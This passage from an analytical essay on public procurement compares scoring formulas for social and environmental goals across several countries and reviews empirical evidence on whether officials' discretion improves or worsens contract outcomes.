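Ponce Solé argues that officials must not fix all their choices in advance. British lawyers call doing so *fettering* discretion. An authority may adopt a general policy, but it has to listen to someone who gives a good reason for an exception. In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court annulled part of a decree on medicine prices because it replaced a discretionary review with an automatic calculation based on one parameter. The case did not involve AI, and the same reasoning would count against a published scoring formula that people apply by hand.

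Contract awards differ from medicine prices because the bidders are competing with one another and have designed their offers around the published criteria. If the council makes an exception for a firm with an excellent idea that the formula ignores, that is unfair to rivals who left out similar ideas because they would earn no points. The council can reduce the problem by asking suppliers about the criteria before publishing them. If the formula still picks a bid that makes no sense, the council can cancel the competition and start again with better criteria, which takes time but gives every bidder the same chance to respond.

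## What happened when policy goals were given numbers

Several governments have added social and environmental goals to bid scoring without first settling whether those goals can be measured on the same scale as money. Four schemes have run long enough, or are large enough, to compare.

| Scheme | What helps a bidder | How much | Who set the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Black ownership and other listed goals | Up to 20 points in 100, or 10 on large contracts | Parliament, in 2000 |
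| California road contracts | Being a small firm | A 5% price preference | State legislature |
| Norway | Lower climate and environmental impact | At least 30% of the weight | The government, from 2024; Parliament, from 2026 |
| UK central government | Promised social benefits | At least 10% of the score | Cabinet Office, from 2021 |

California's daily rate for road delay and the Dutch environmental indicator both start from an estimate of harm. But the figures in the table are round numbers chosen by politicians and ministries, so how much public money is tied to each one depends on details that few voters see.

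### Points for ownership in South Africa

For contracts of up to 50 million rand, South African authorities score price out of 80 and add up to 20 preference points:

price points = 80 × (1 − (bid − lowest)/lowest)

A bid 25% above the lowest loses 80 × 0.25 = 20 points on price, which a full preference score makes up. If the lowest bidder bids 10 million rand and has no preference points, a rival with all 20 preference points can bid 12.5 million and tie. Above 50 million rand, the split between price and preference is 90 to 10, and full preference offsets a price about 11% higher. The authority must normally choose the highest scorer, though it can pick another bid on objective grounds.

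For years the preference points depended on a firm's official rating for black economic empowerment, which covers ownership, management, training and purchases from black-owned suppliers. Since January 2023 each authority has chosen its own goals and announced how many points each is worth.

The 25% premium is a maximum. A winner with 20 points whose rival has 18 gains an advantage of only 2 points, worth 2.5% of the lowest price. When most serious bidders hold good ratings, the points add little to the price and change few awards. They may still have had a large effect before bidding, by persuading firms to bring in black shareholders and managers to compete at all. South Africa has no agreed figure for the average premium, and to estimate it a researcher would need the prices and points of the losing bids as well as the winning ones.

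As with other relative scoring, a losing bid can change the winner. Suppose A bids 100 with 10 preference points and B bids 112 with 20. B wins with 90.4 points to A's 90. If a third firm with no preference points bids 95, it loses, but A now wins instead of B.

It is harder to tell who benefits from preference points than who wins contracts. Points for ownership benefit owners first, and help workers or poor districts only if owners hire and buy differently. The judicial commission on state capture, chaired by Raymond Zondo, reported in 2022 that officials lacked clear guidance on what to do when preference and value for money conflict, and it recommended putting value for money first. Finance minister Enoch Godongwana has complained of corruption, inferior work and "failure to sufficiently stimulate local industries", according to SAnews' *Godongwana notes Constitutional Court judgment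 on Public Procurement Act* (2026). He was defending a new law and did not blame the points formula in particular, but the problems he listed suggest that the policy has not met its goals.

That law, the Public Procurement Act of 2024, would have put government buying under a single framework, with wider preference measures in its fourth chapter. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down on 17 September 2026. Broughton's *Procurement Act struck down by Concourt* (2026) reports that the court found the public consultation inadequate. *ConCourt strikes down Public Procurement Act over flawed public participation process* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that Parliament received more than 2,000 comments and considered only a fifth of them. The court did not suspend its order because the Act had never come into operation, and it left Parliament free to start again.

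The court did not decide whether the preference measures were constitutional, as the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr stresses in *Reflections On The Constitutional Court's Public Procurement Act Judgment* (2026). The firm adds that buyers are again working under the 34 pieces of legislation that the Act was meant to tidy up. Those include the Preferential Procurement Policy Framework Act of 2000 and the 2022 regulations. The firm's earlier *'New Dawn' for Public Procurement in South Africa* identified both as the rules in force until the new Act began. The 80/20 formula therefore still applies.

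### Small firms on Californian roads

California gives small firms a 5% preference on road contracts funded without federal money. When officials compare bids, they subtract 5% of the lowest bid from a small firm's price, up to $50,000, but they pay the winner its original bid. Federally funded contracts carry no preference, so researchers can compare contracts with and without it, which they cannot do in South Africa.

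In theory the preference could save the state money. Suppose firms undercut one another in an open auction, and a small firm's bid is treated as 5 lower than it is. If a large firm can do the job for 100 and a small one for 110, the large firm wins at 110 without the preference but has to go down to 105 with it, so the state saves 5. But if the small firm can do the job for 103, the large firm wins at 103 without the preference and the small firm wins at 105 with it, so the state pays 2 more. Whether the state gains depends on how far apart the firms' costs usually are, and on both firms bidding.

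California gave small firms a 5% bid preference on road contracts funded only by the state, but not on those with federal aid. *Are Bid Preferences Benign?* (Marion, 2007) compared the two kinds of contract and found that procurement cost 3.8% more where the preference applied. It attributed the difference to large, low-cost firms bidding less often. The size of the difference supports this explanation. On any single award, the state can pay at most about 5% extra to prefer a small firm over a given large firm's bid, and it pays nothing extra when a large firm wins. An average of 3.8% is too high to come only from the premiums paid to small winners, so the bids themselves must have been higher.

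A weakness of Marion's comparison is that projects that qualify for federal money may differ in kind from those that do not. In *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (2011), Elena Krasnokutskaya and Katja Seim instead estimated firms' costs of preparing a bid and doing the work, then simulated preferences of different sizes. Their main finding is that the assessment of a preference changes significantly once firms can decide whether to bid. An analyst who reruns last year's awards with a bigger discount but the same bids will get the wrong answer, because the discount also changes which firms compete. Software that recommends weights from past tenders would make the same mistake unless its designers had modelled firms' decisions to bid.

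Both studies are about prices, entry and who wins. Neither can show whether the favoured firms grew into strong competitors, which is the usual argument for helping them. A legislature can use the studies to estimate what it pays to steer contracts to small firms, but not to tell whether doing so will increase competition in ten years' time.

### Thirty per cent of what?

Since January 2024, Norwegian authorities that weight their award criteria have had to give climate and the environment at least 30% of the total weight. Those that only rank their criteria should put the environment among the top three. Uysal's *Towards Mandatory Green Public Procurement in Europe* describes two exceptions. An authority can set environmental requirements in the specification instead, if these clearly do more for the environment and it explains why in the tender documents. It can also omit the criterion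 if the purchase by its nature has an insignificant impact.

The 30% environmental weight is less precise than it looks. In *Nye klima- og miljøkrav i offentlige anskaffelser*, slides for the government's procurement agency, Sinnathamby (2024) asked "30% of what?" and pointed out that any weight implies a willingness to pay. For example, if a tender gives 70 points for price and 30 for the environment, the weighting implies how much more the buyer would pay for a bid with full environmental points than for a cheaper one with none.

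| How the authority scores price | Premium that full environmental marks offset |
|---|---|
| 70 × lowest price / bid price | 75% |
| 70 × (1 − (bid − lowest)/lowest) | 43% |
| Falls in a straight line from 70 to 0 at 20% above the lowest price | 9% |

All three authorities would comply with the rule. An authority would also comply if its environmental criterion was so easy that every bidder got full marks, leaving price to decide everything. In *Leveraging AI for sustainable public procurement*, Andhov, Darnall and Andhov list consistent weighting of preset criteria among the benefits of AI, but a program would apply such an easy criterion just as consistently.

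Uysal notes that even with a demanding criterion, a supplier that offers nothing for the climate can still win if its price is low enough. KOFA, Norway's complaints board for public procurement, therefore spends much of its time on whether a fixed requirement would have worked better. The official guidance favours requiring a standard when every supplier can meet it, but the advantage of a requirement becomes doubtful when it is well below what the market could offer.

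People disagree about how strict the board is. Uysal reads its decisions as strict about reasons, since it can find a breach for a missing justification even if the requirement was in fact better for the environment, but more relaxed about the size of the benefit, since it accepts a marginal improvement. After a case about the hospitals' purchasing body, the auditing journal Revregn (2024) concluded that the bar for using requirements seemed low. An Oslo court, however, has criticised the board for giving authorities too little discretion, given how difficult environmental effects are to measure.

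The second exception has also led to odd distinctions. Advice on buying electricity counted as harmless to the climate because the contract covered the advice, not the electricity, but a labour-market training course didn't count as harmless because the trainees would be driving heavy vehicles.

### What the Norwegian evaluations measured

The procurement agency, DFØ, used AI to extract requirements and criteria from tenders issued in 2023 and 2024. DFØ's *30 prosent vekting av miljø i offentlige anskaffelser* (2024) reports more environmental weighting, more environmental requirements and fewer tenders with neither, with the clearest progress in transport and construction. Quality checks found moderate uncertainty in the results and greater uncertainty in how the software sorted requirements by type. The agency's revised action plan reports the same trend, which DFØ describes as especially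 positive since weighting became compulsory.

These findings are about documents, but DFØ ended its own presentation with a reminder that the actual effect on climate and environment matters most. According to minutes from January 2025, several buyers asked DFØ for better facts about what different criteria achieve, so that each authority would not have to work it out alone (DFØ, 2025).

Bruvoll, Handberg and colleagues (2025) evaluated the agency's guidance, but not the 30% rule itself, in *Kunnskapsgrunnlag for revisjon av handlingsplan for økt andel klima og miljøvennlige offentlige*. Users liked the guidance, and Bruvoll and colleagues concluded from two case studies that buyers who followed it made purchases with lower emissions than they would have otherwise. The researchers found the size of the effects hard to judge, partly because the savings occur far up the supply chain, and warned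 that authorities must follow up contracts to make sure the savings are real.

Their figures also suggest a problem with a uniform minimum. Norwegian public purchases had a carbon footprint of about 10.3 million tonnes in 2021, and construction made up a fifth of it. Cutting the footprint of construction by 10% would save as much as halving that of the retail goods category, yet a flat 30% minimum gives both the same share of attention. Statens vegvesen, the national roads agency, made a similar point when it asked the government for enough discretion to put its environmental effort where the savings are greatest.

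In October 2026 the roads agency, which spends about 40 billion kroner a year, used its freedom to stop paying extra for low-carbon materials whose production is covered by the EU's emissions trading system. It gave lack of money as the reason. Emails indicate that the transport ministry had instructed it to make the change (Tveitdal, 2026, *Statens vegvesen droppet klimakrav etter instruks fra departementet*). Marianne Dragsten, a procurement lawyer, said the new practice may be illegal because the law refers to a purchase's total footprint, including the production of materials (Tveitdal, 2026, *Reagerer på ny praksis i Statens vegvesen*). The agency does not share her concern.

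The new practice has an economic argument in its favour, whatever its motive. Emissions trading caps the total that European steel and cement plants may emit. If a road builder buys cleaner cement, the plant that makes it needs fewer allowances and can sell the spare ones to another plant, which then emits more. Europe's total emissions may therefore not fall, even though the road's footprint does. The head of the cement producer Heidelberg Materials in Norway replied that the decision could sharply slow climate investment in steel, cement and aluminium. His company has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, since companies are unlikely to build cleaner plants without customers who will pay for the output. The two sides in effect disagree about whether the quantity measured under the law reflects the law's purpose.

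Parliament had strengthened the rule only three months before the agency changed its practice. Since July 2026 the 30% minimum has been part of the procurement statute itself, in section 5b of Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 26*. According to NKRF's *Endringene i anskaffelsesloven trer i kraft 1. juli* (2025), the same reform lets the government adopt standard minimum environmental requirements by regulation.

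In 2019 Oslo announced that all the city's building sites would have to be emission-free by 2025, and nearly all of them now are, according to its climate service, KlimaOslo. A builder with diesel excavators cannot win a contract there by offering a lower price. This result covers emissions on the site, which inspectors can see, but not those from making the concrete. Nationally, 60% of the vehicles public bodies acquired in 2023 were zero-emission, which DFØ credits to a separate zero-emission rule, but the share levelled off in 2024.

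### Promises that a buyer can check

The legal limits on environmental weights in Europe come largely from *EVN Wienstrom* (2003), a case about an electricity contract. Austria had invited bids to supply federal offices in Carinthia, giving 55% of the weight to price and 45% to electricity from renewable sources. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the renewable criterion unlawful for other reasons, but it accepted the 45% weight, even though such a criterion might not increase the amount of renewable electricity produced.

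The offices expected to use 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year, and bidders earned points only for renewable electricity they could supply beyond that amount. A company selling 1,000 gigawatt-hours of hydropower to other customers would therefore outscore one selling 100, although the offices would use the same amount from either. The criterion favoured larger suppliers, and the court held that it had no link to the contract. The authority had also not asked for evidence it could use to check bidders' claims. The court reasoned that an authority cannot treat bidders equally without effective verification, because it cannot tell an honest bid from an inflated one.

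British social value scoring has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A 2012 Act required authorities to consider the wider benefits of the services they buy. Since January 2021, central government departments have had to give social value at least 10% of the total score on larger contracts. Bidders promise apprenticeships, jobs for unemployed people, or cuts in emissions. Under central guidance, officials should judge the quality of these plans as well as the amount promised, so that big companies do not win on volume alone.

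Many local councils add up the social benefits that bidders promise by using lists of proxy values, most often the National TOMs (themes, outcomes and measures), which assign an amount in pounds to each local job or hour of volunteering. The values let a council compare different kinds of promises, but they depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Hiring a long-term unemployed resident saves the public a large amount in welfare payments and greatly helps that person, while hiring a resident away from a nearby firm does little of either.

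Suppose a council values each local job at £30,000, gives 10 points to the bid with the highest total, and scores the others in proportion. Firm A promises 10 jobs and firm B promises 20, so A gets 5 points and B gets 10. B wins the contract but hires only 8 people, two fewer than A promised. If the contract had charged B £30,000 for each missing job, B would owe £360,000, and would probably have promised only 8 jobs. California's A+B road contracts charge contractors for late days in the same way.

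There is little evidence on how many social value promises in British contracts are kept. Staff examine the promises during the competition, but responsibility for delivery then passes to contract managers who may have had no part in it. The yearly performance reports required by the Procurement Act 2023 should provide better evidence. Authorities must publish at least three indicators for most contracts above £5 million, but none has to concern social value, and the first annual results are only now appearing. For now, totals of promised social value are weak evidence that people got jobs.

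### The EU's proposed quality weight

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed extending minimum weights to the whole Union through a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the three main procurement directives. Quality would normally count for at least 30% of the assessment, and at least 50% for labour-intensive contracts, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar villkoren för offentliga affärer*. A buyer could go below these minimums if it explained how it would secure quality by other means, such as minimum requirements.

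Norway's 30% minimum is for the environment, while the Commission's would also cover social conditions, innovation, security and a preference for European products, with wide freedom for buyers to choose among them. An authority could meet the whole minimum with points for European content alone. Bellona Europa, an environmental group, objects to the proposal for this reason and wants clearer binding requirements. Overøye (2026) is more hopeful in *Klima og miljø er ikke begravet*, and thinks the proposal gives climate and environment an important role. A chapter on green procurement would let the Commission set binding requirements for products such as batteries and building materials. Uysal adds that the Ecodesign Regulation already lets the EU set minimum weights of 15–30% for the environmental qualities of particular products.

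The proposal must also serve industrial policy and competition. Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen föreslår nya upphandlingsregler* (2026) links it to the falling number of bidders for European contracts and to worries about strategic dependence on foreign suppliers. These aims can conflict, since a preference for European goods may discourage some of the bidders the reform is meant to attract.

Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposed regulation, which would apply two years after entering into force. Norway, which follows EU procurement rules without being a member, postponed much of its own planned procurement law to wait for it. A regulation would leave Norway less room for national variations than the directives do, according to Mondaq's *EU med forslag til ny anskaffelsesforordning*, and Norway had asked the Commission to keep directives. The final wording will determine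 whether Norway could keep a stricter national rule such as the 30% environmental rule.

### Why numbers drift from goals

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about the money supply and observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

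South Africa's points for black ownership are a clear example. When no contract depended on shareholding, a company with black shareholders was probably one in which black people had some power. Once shareholding earned points, companies had a reason to acquire black shareholders without giving them any power. South Africans call this *fronting*, and a 2013 Act made it a crime. The Austrian electricity criterion and the Italian average-bid auctions had related problems. The Austrian criterion measured something close to the goal instead of the goal itself, and the Italian auctions let bidders influence the measure. These problems can occur without cheating. A British bidder who writes excellent social value statements will beat one who is better at training apprentices but worse at describing the training.

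Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a second kind of drift in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When somebody has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. A catering firm illustrates how this works. It divides its managers' effort between recruiting local people, r, which the council counts, and training them, t, which it does not. The firm gains 6 from each unit of either, because it needs capable staff, and the council adds a reward b for each unit of recruiting. Effort costs the firm

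(r² + t²)/2 + rt/2

where the last term means that more of one task makes the other harder, since the same managers do both. The firm does best by choosing r = 4(b + 3)/3 and t = 2(6 − b)/3.

| Reward for recruiting | Recruiting | Training | Value to the council if both count equally | Value if training counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
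| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The reward triples recruiting and ends training. If the council values a unit of each equally, it is still better off, before counting what it pays. But if a unit of training is worth more than twice a unit of recruiting, every increase in the reward leaves the council worse off. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that, in general, the case for rewarding one task weakens as its competing tasks become harder to measure. A flat payment can therefore be the best contract even when one task is easy to count.

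The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort. If new recruits made training easier, for example by filling a half-empty class, rewarding recruitment would increase both. The result also suggests that separating the tasks could help. For example, a council could pay a college to train the recruits and the caterer to employ them.

### A bad number or no number

Supporters of these schemes can accept all of this and ask what the alternative is, which is usually a statement in a strategy document. A United Nations review cited by Andhov and colleagues found that 62% of OECD national governments had developed green criteria or guidelines for at least one type of product, but only half of those governments made them compulsory.

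Before 2024, Norway required authorities to include environmental criteria only "where relevant", and the 30% weighting applied only to authorities that chose to use them. Uysal reports an argument from the time that no one could rely on the provision in court, since an authority could nearly always find circumstances that excused it. A losing bidder can now complain if the 30% weighting is missing. In the case of the training course with heavy vehicles, the complaints board called for the authority to cancel its tender. Uysal observes that the board mainly protects fair competition between bidders, and whether a breach leads to cancellation depends on its effect on competition, not on how much carbon was at stake. The environment still benefits somewhat when rival bidders complain about breaches.

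Putting a number on a policy goal also makes failure easier to detect. Marion could estimate the cost of California's preference for small firms because it was a fixed 5% that applied to some contracts and not to others. If the state had instead told its engineers to be sympathetic to small firms, the cost might have been higher, and no one could have calculated it. When the Norwegian roads agency stopped paying for cleaner materials, journalists and lawyers could cite a specific provision against it within weeks.

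This defence works best for numbers that authorities check after the award. An aspiration that everyone ignores does no good, but it does almost no harm either. Giving a 10% weight to promises that nobody checks can send a contract to a more expensive supplier and penalise the firm that promised only what it could deliver. A council without the staff to check promises about jobs might therefore do better to leave them out of the score.

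## Whether discretion improves or worsens contract outcomes

A council that leaves local jobs out of the score can still let its officials consider them when choosing suppliers. Kelman argued that officials with this discretion make better purchases, while supporters of binding rules expect them to favour their friends. Economists have tested both claims on real contracts, and the results vary between countries and even between offices in the same country.

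### Comparing contracts on either side of a threshold

Comparing all contracts awarded with discretion to all those awarded without it would be misleading, because officials often save flexible procedures for emergencies. An urgent school roof repair, for example, may run late whichever procedure they use. Researchers need contracts that differ only in how much discretion officials had, and procurement law often creates these by accident.

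In Italy in the early 2000s, an authority could fairly easily limit an auction to firms it had invited if it valued the works below €300,000. Above that value, it almost always had to let any qualified firm bid. A job valued at €295,000 is much like one valued at €305,000, so if jobs just below the threshold finish sooner than jobs just above it, the extra discretion is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design.

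Officials who may restrict an auction do not always do so, and researchers correct for this with a division:

effect of discretion = jump in the outcome / jump in the use of discretion

For example, if jobs just below the threshold run 2 days less late on average, and restricted auctions are 10 percentage points more common there, each restricted auction reduces delay by about 20 days (2 ÷ 0.10). Dividing by 0.10 also multiplies any error in the 2-day estimate by ten.

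The method fails if officials choose which side of the threshold a job falls on. An engineer who values a job at €310,000 can bring it down to €299,000 by leaving out a fence. Contracts then pile up just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*. Suppose there are 100 jobs on each side, the same on average, and discretion has no effect. Officials then move 20 well-planned jobs, which would each run only 50 days late, from above the threshold to below it.

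| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 100 jobs, 100 days late on average | 100 jobs, 100 days late on average |
| After the move | 120 jobs, 92 days late | 80 jobs, 113 days late |

Discretion now appears to save three weeks. Researchers can drop the kinds of contract that bunch, or study a change in the law instead. They can also use the bunching itself, by comparing the average for the whole group with what contracts further from the threshold would predict. In the example, the average for all 200 jobs is still 100 days, because moving a job across the threshold does not change how late it runs. If the group's average is better than predicted, the discretion that officials gained by moving jobs probably helped.

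### Repeat winners in Italy

Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, applied the threshold method to Italian construction works from 2000 to 2005. Just below €300,000, restricted auctions were about 13 percentage points more common, and the chance that the winner had won another contract from the same buyer within a year was about 5 points higher, compared with an average of about 10%. Dividing the second difference by the first implies that restricting an auction raised that chance by roughly 33 points, with a wide margin of error.

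In most of their estimates, Coviello and colleagues found that discretion made no clear difference to price, delays or cost overruns. A buyer with discretion might hire the same firm again because it does good work or because it pays bribes. In a VoxEU column, the researchers add that contractors chosen again after an earlier win finished sooner, and that firms with better records were more likely to win other contracts. Both findings fit good work better than bribery as the reason for rehiring.

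However, the lack of a clear effect on delays is only weak evidence that discretion makes no difference. Jobs just below the threshold were delayed about 5 days less, with a margin of error of about 25 days, so discretion could have done moderate good or harm. The researchers also had to leave out road works because of bunching, and those may be the contracts on which officials most wanted discretion.

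A later study, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022), examines the bunched contracts across about 10,000 Italian administrations and thresholds at €200,000 and €300,000. Ministries, the road authority and other bodies run by appointed officials kept many contracts just below the thresholds, but municipalities and provinces, whose leaders face elections, did not. Where officials manipulated the contract value, fewer firms bid and the effect on price was mixed, but the works finished faster, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. The same suppliers won more often, and they were less likely to be at risk of financial default.

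After a 2006 reform moved the thresholds, appointed officials manipulated fewer contract values and used less discretion, and their results got worse. This makes it more likely that discretion had caused the earlier improvement. But the officials were breaking the law to get that discretion, and the results do not show that they were honest. In the model that Coviello and colleagues use, an official who takes a bribe from the best builder also gets a good building, but at a higher price.

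### Politicians' firms and suspected firms

Evidence from a later Italian reform is less favourable. In July 2011 the government raised the limit for negotiated awards of public works from €500,000 to €1 million, though buyers still had to consult at least ten firms on the contracts newly below the limit. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) examines 9,079 municipal tenders worth between €200,000 and €800,000, and compares the change in contracts above €500,000 with the change in smaller contracts, whose rules stayed the same. For example, if the share of connected winners rose by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second, the estimated effect of the reform would be 2 points.

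About 8% of winners were politically connected, meaning that one of their managers or shareholders was, or had ever been, a local politician. The reform caused a large increase in the share of contracts that went to connected firms, and it led to winners with lower labour productivity before the award. Fewer firms took part, but the mix of bidders was otherwise similar, which suggests that officials picked worse firms from much the same group.

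A connection does not prove favouritism. Italian law stops a town's mayor and councillors from owning or managing a firm that wins the town's contracts, so many of these politicians must have held office elsewhere or in the past. The fall in productivity is harder to explain innocently, because it occurred along with the rise in connected winners, mainly in municipalities that scored badly on a combined measure of corruption risk, education and openness.

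To measure corruption more directly, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, matched more than 200,000 auctions for public works between 2000 and 2016 to a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic security agency suspected of crimes. They treated a firm as suspect if the agency had flagged an owner or top employee for corruption. Such firms won 17% of the works. The researchers then compared different procedures used by the same authority.

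| Procedure | Chance of a suspect winner, compared with less discretionary auctions |
|---|---|
| Negotiated, over all such auctions | No higher |
| Negotiated, with too few firms invited | 1.9 points higher (11%) |
| Scoring of price and other criteria | 1 point higher (6%) |

The last row is relevant to weighted scoring because officials can use quality marks to favour a firm without breaking any rule. The same scoring auctions had higher award prices but smaller cost overruns, so the quality marks may also have helped honest officials choose better builders.

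Negotiated awards grew from 10% of auctions in 2006 to 60% in 2012, as Italy raised the limits on their use. A rough calculation shows why this added few suspect winners. Out of every 100 auctions, about 50 more became negotiated. Officials invited enough firms to 83% of negotiated auctions, so only 8 or 9 of those 50 had too few. A risk 1.9 percentage points higher on those 8 or 9 adds fewer than 0.2 suspect winners per 100 auctions. Decarolis and colleagues estimate a smaller overall increase, 0.05%, and compare it with a 14% reduction in delays.

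These comparisons are less secure than a clean threshold design, because suspicion does not establish guilt and an authority may choose different procedures for different kinds of work. They are still compatible with the results from the municipalities, since a builder who used to sit on a neighbouring town's council can win a contract through an old friendship without attracting the security agency's attention.

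### Higher prices in Hungary, better results in Washington

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform that let buyers use a high-discretion procedure below a certain contract value. Contracts bunched below the threshold, so he combined the reform with a model of how buyers choose a procedure. Discretion raised prices, sent contracts to less productive firms and helped firms with connections. In the Czech Republic, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) examined construction contracts around threshold changes in 2012 and 2016. They found that contracts bunched there too and that limiting discretion lowered final prices.

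*Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) found the opposite in the United States. Federal officials there can use simplified procedures for purchases below a threshold, with fewer rules and less oversight. The paper used a change in that threshold and found that contracts subject to more scrutiny performed worse after the award. Scrutiny also changed what agencies bought. If the threshold is $150,000, an office that needs 16 machines at $10,000 each might buy 15, or give up on the purchase.

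Part of this disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Coviello and colleagues point out that the Hungarian data don't show how contracts turned out after the award. Suppose an open auction awards a repair job for €260,000, and a 14% overrun brings the cost to €296,400. If an official instead invites better builders and awards the job for €265,000, a 10% overrun brings the cost to €291,500. A researcher comparing only award prices would conclude that discretion wasted €5,000, although it saved €4,900 in the end.

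Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2025) found this pattern in US defence contracts. A regulation requiring agencies to advertise certain contract opportunities attracted more bidders and lowered award prices, but it also led to more overruns and delays. In the Hungarian case, there was probably no similar benefit from discretion, because a less productive firm with good connections is unlikely to do better work, but prices alone cannot rule it out.

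### Officers and auditors in Punjab

The government of Punjab, Pakistan, let researchers decide which procurement officers got more freedom, which governments rarely do. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment, which involved 600 officers in 26 districts, in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. Normally, an officer who buys printer paper needs approval from a government auditor before the supplier gets paid. The experiment shifted some authority from these auditors to some of the officers, and offered some officers extra pay for good performance.

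Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% on average without reducing quality, while performance pay had a small average effect. Both effects varied by auditor. Some auditors approved purchases promptly, while others tended to hold them back until the end of the financial year.

| | Auditor approves promptly | Auditor delays approvals |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy for the officer | Little effect on prices | Lower prices |
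| Performance pay for the officer | Lower prices | Little effect on prices |

A supplier who expects to wait eight months for payment will charge more, and an officer cannot bargain that premium away, however large the officer's bonus. Taking power from the auditor removes the cause of the delay. When the auditor approves payment promptly, the officer's effort limits the result, so a bonus helps and extra autonomy adds little.

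The auditors in the experiment already had discretion over when to approve a purchase, and some used it badly, so the experiment did not compare discretion with no discretion. A government that adds another layer of approval to control its buyers may just give a second person discretion to misuse.

VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that approval before purchase probably does more harm than good in many places, and favours autonomy combined with rigorous audits afterwards. It also acknowledges that the job may attract more dishonest applicants once people know that buyers have more freedom, a risk that a short experiment cannot detect. What is being bought also matters, because an auditor can compare the price of a box of paper in two offices but has no such comparison for a bridge.

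### How much depends on the buyer

Officials who follow the same rules get very different results. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, compared prices for narrowly defined items across 16 million public purchases in Russia. Individual officials and the organisations that managed the purchases together accounted for 39% of the variation in price. This figure doesn't measure potential savings, because if prices for one type of pen ranged only from 10 to 11 roubles, officials and organisations could account for 39% of the variation and there would still be little to save. It also includes the effect of organisations, since a good buyer in a hospital that pays its bills late may still get poor prices.

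Buyers who paid less did not get worse goods. They also did better on other measures of spending quality, which suggests skill rather than a habit of buying cheap products.

The same study found that the effect of a policy preference depends on who applies it. Russia's bidding preference for domestic suppliers substantially improved purchasing, but only where ineffective officials ran it. One possible reason is that poor buyers attract few bids, so a preference that brings in more domestic firms gives them competition that good buyers already have. California's preference for small firms, by contrast, raised costs. An estimate of what a social goal costs one government may therefore be a bad guide to what it costs another, even if both use the same formula.

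In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) compared 187 countries on how far the law restricts buyers' discretion, what buyers do in practice, and how procurement turns out. Countries with better practice had better results, but stricter laws were associated with better results only where the public sector had little capacity.

Their model explains why by combining Kelman's argument with the case for binding rules. A strict law stops a capable official from excluding a bad builder. But when an official cannot tell good builders from bad ones, the law takes away no useful discretion and stops her from excluding firms out of ignorance or for a bribe.

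The evidence for the first half of this argument is weaker than for the second. Bosio and colleagues found no sign that stricter laws improve results in countries with capable governments, but they did not find that stricter laws make results worse. Countries with weak public sectors also differ from the rest in many other ways, such as the strength of their courts and the number of firms able to build a bridge. The Italian and American studies give better evidence that strict rules can do harm, because each compares contracts within one country.

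### The priority lane for protective equipment

In spring 2020 British hospitals were short of masks and gowns, and the government bought them without the usual competitions, as the law allows in extreme urgency. Thousands of firms offered to supply them. Officials set up a high-priority lane for offers that were referred by ministers, members of Parliament, peers and senior officials.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in November 2020 that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the high-priority lane for protective equipment had won contracts (nearly 10%), compared with 104 of the 14,892 suppliers outside it (0.7%). By the end of July 2020, the government had awarded pandemic contracts worth £10.5 billion without competition.

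The difference in success rates does not by itself prove favouritism. A manufacturer with a warehouse full of masks may have been more likely to get a minister's attention than someone who had yet to find a supplier. But an equally good manufacturer who knew no politicians joined a much longer queue, and because sellers had many other customers at the time, a delay of a few days could lose the sale.

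In January 2022 the High Court ruled that giving two suppliers, PestFix and Ayanda, preferential treatment through the lane was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat suppliers equally. The judge also found that both had offered enough equipment to justify priority on the merits and would very likely have won contracts anyway. The finding of unequal treatment therefore does not show that a fair process would have awarded these two contracts to other suppliers.

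Officials could not realistically have held an ordinary auction in April 2020, but they could have sorted offers by volume, delivery date and proof that the product met the standard. A clerk could have done this with a spreadsheet. Such a rule would have kept the process fast and removed the advantage of knowing a minister. The Italian figures suggest a similar remedy for less urgent purchases, since negotiated awards there carried extra risk only when officials invited too few firms.

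### Honesty, skill and checks on the buyer

The results conflict much less once one accounts for the officials' honesty and skill and the checks on their work. In Italy, officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use one of the riskier procedures in the table above, yet municipalities with at least one suspected official were 1.9 percentage points less likely to use them. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that someone higher up limits discretion in places with a bad reputation, and that corrupt officials exploit the discretion that remains.

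If so, discretion in Italy has a small overall cost partly because it was withheld from people who would have used it badly. A government that relied on the 0.05% figure and gave every office the same discretion could get a worse result.

Skill could explain why Italian ministries used their discretion better than many municipalities did. Coviello and colleagues report that administrations run by appointed officials had better-qualified procurement staff and lower turnover. Officials who stay longer can remember which contractors left work unfinished. Lack of skill can also waste more money than corruption does. Decarolis and colleagues cite earlier research on Italian purchases of standard goods, which attributed overpayment more to inefficiency than to corruption.

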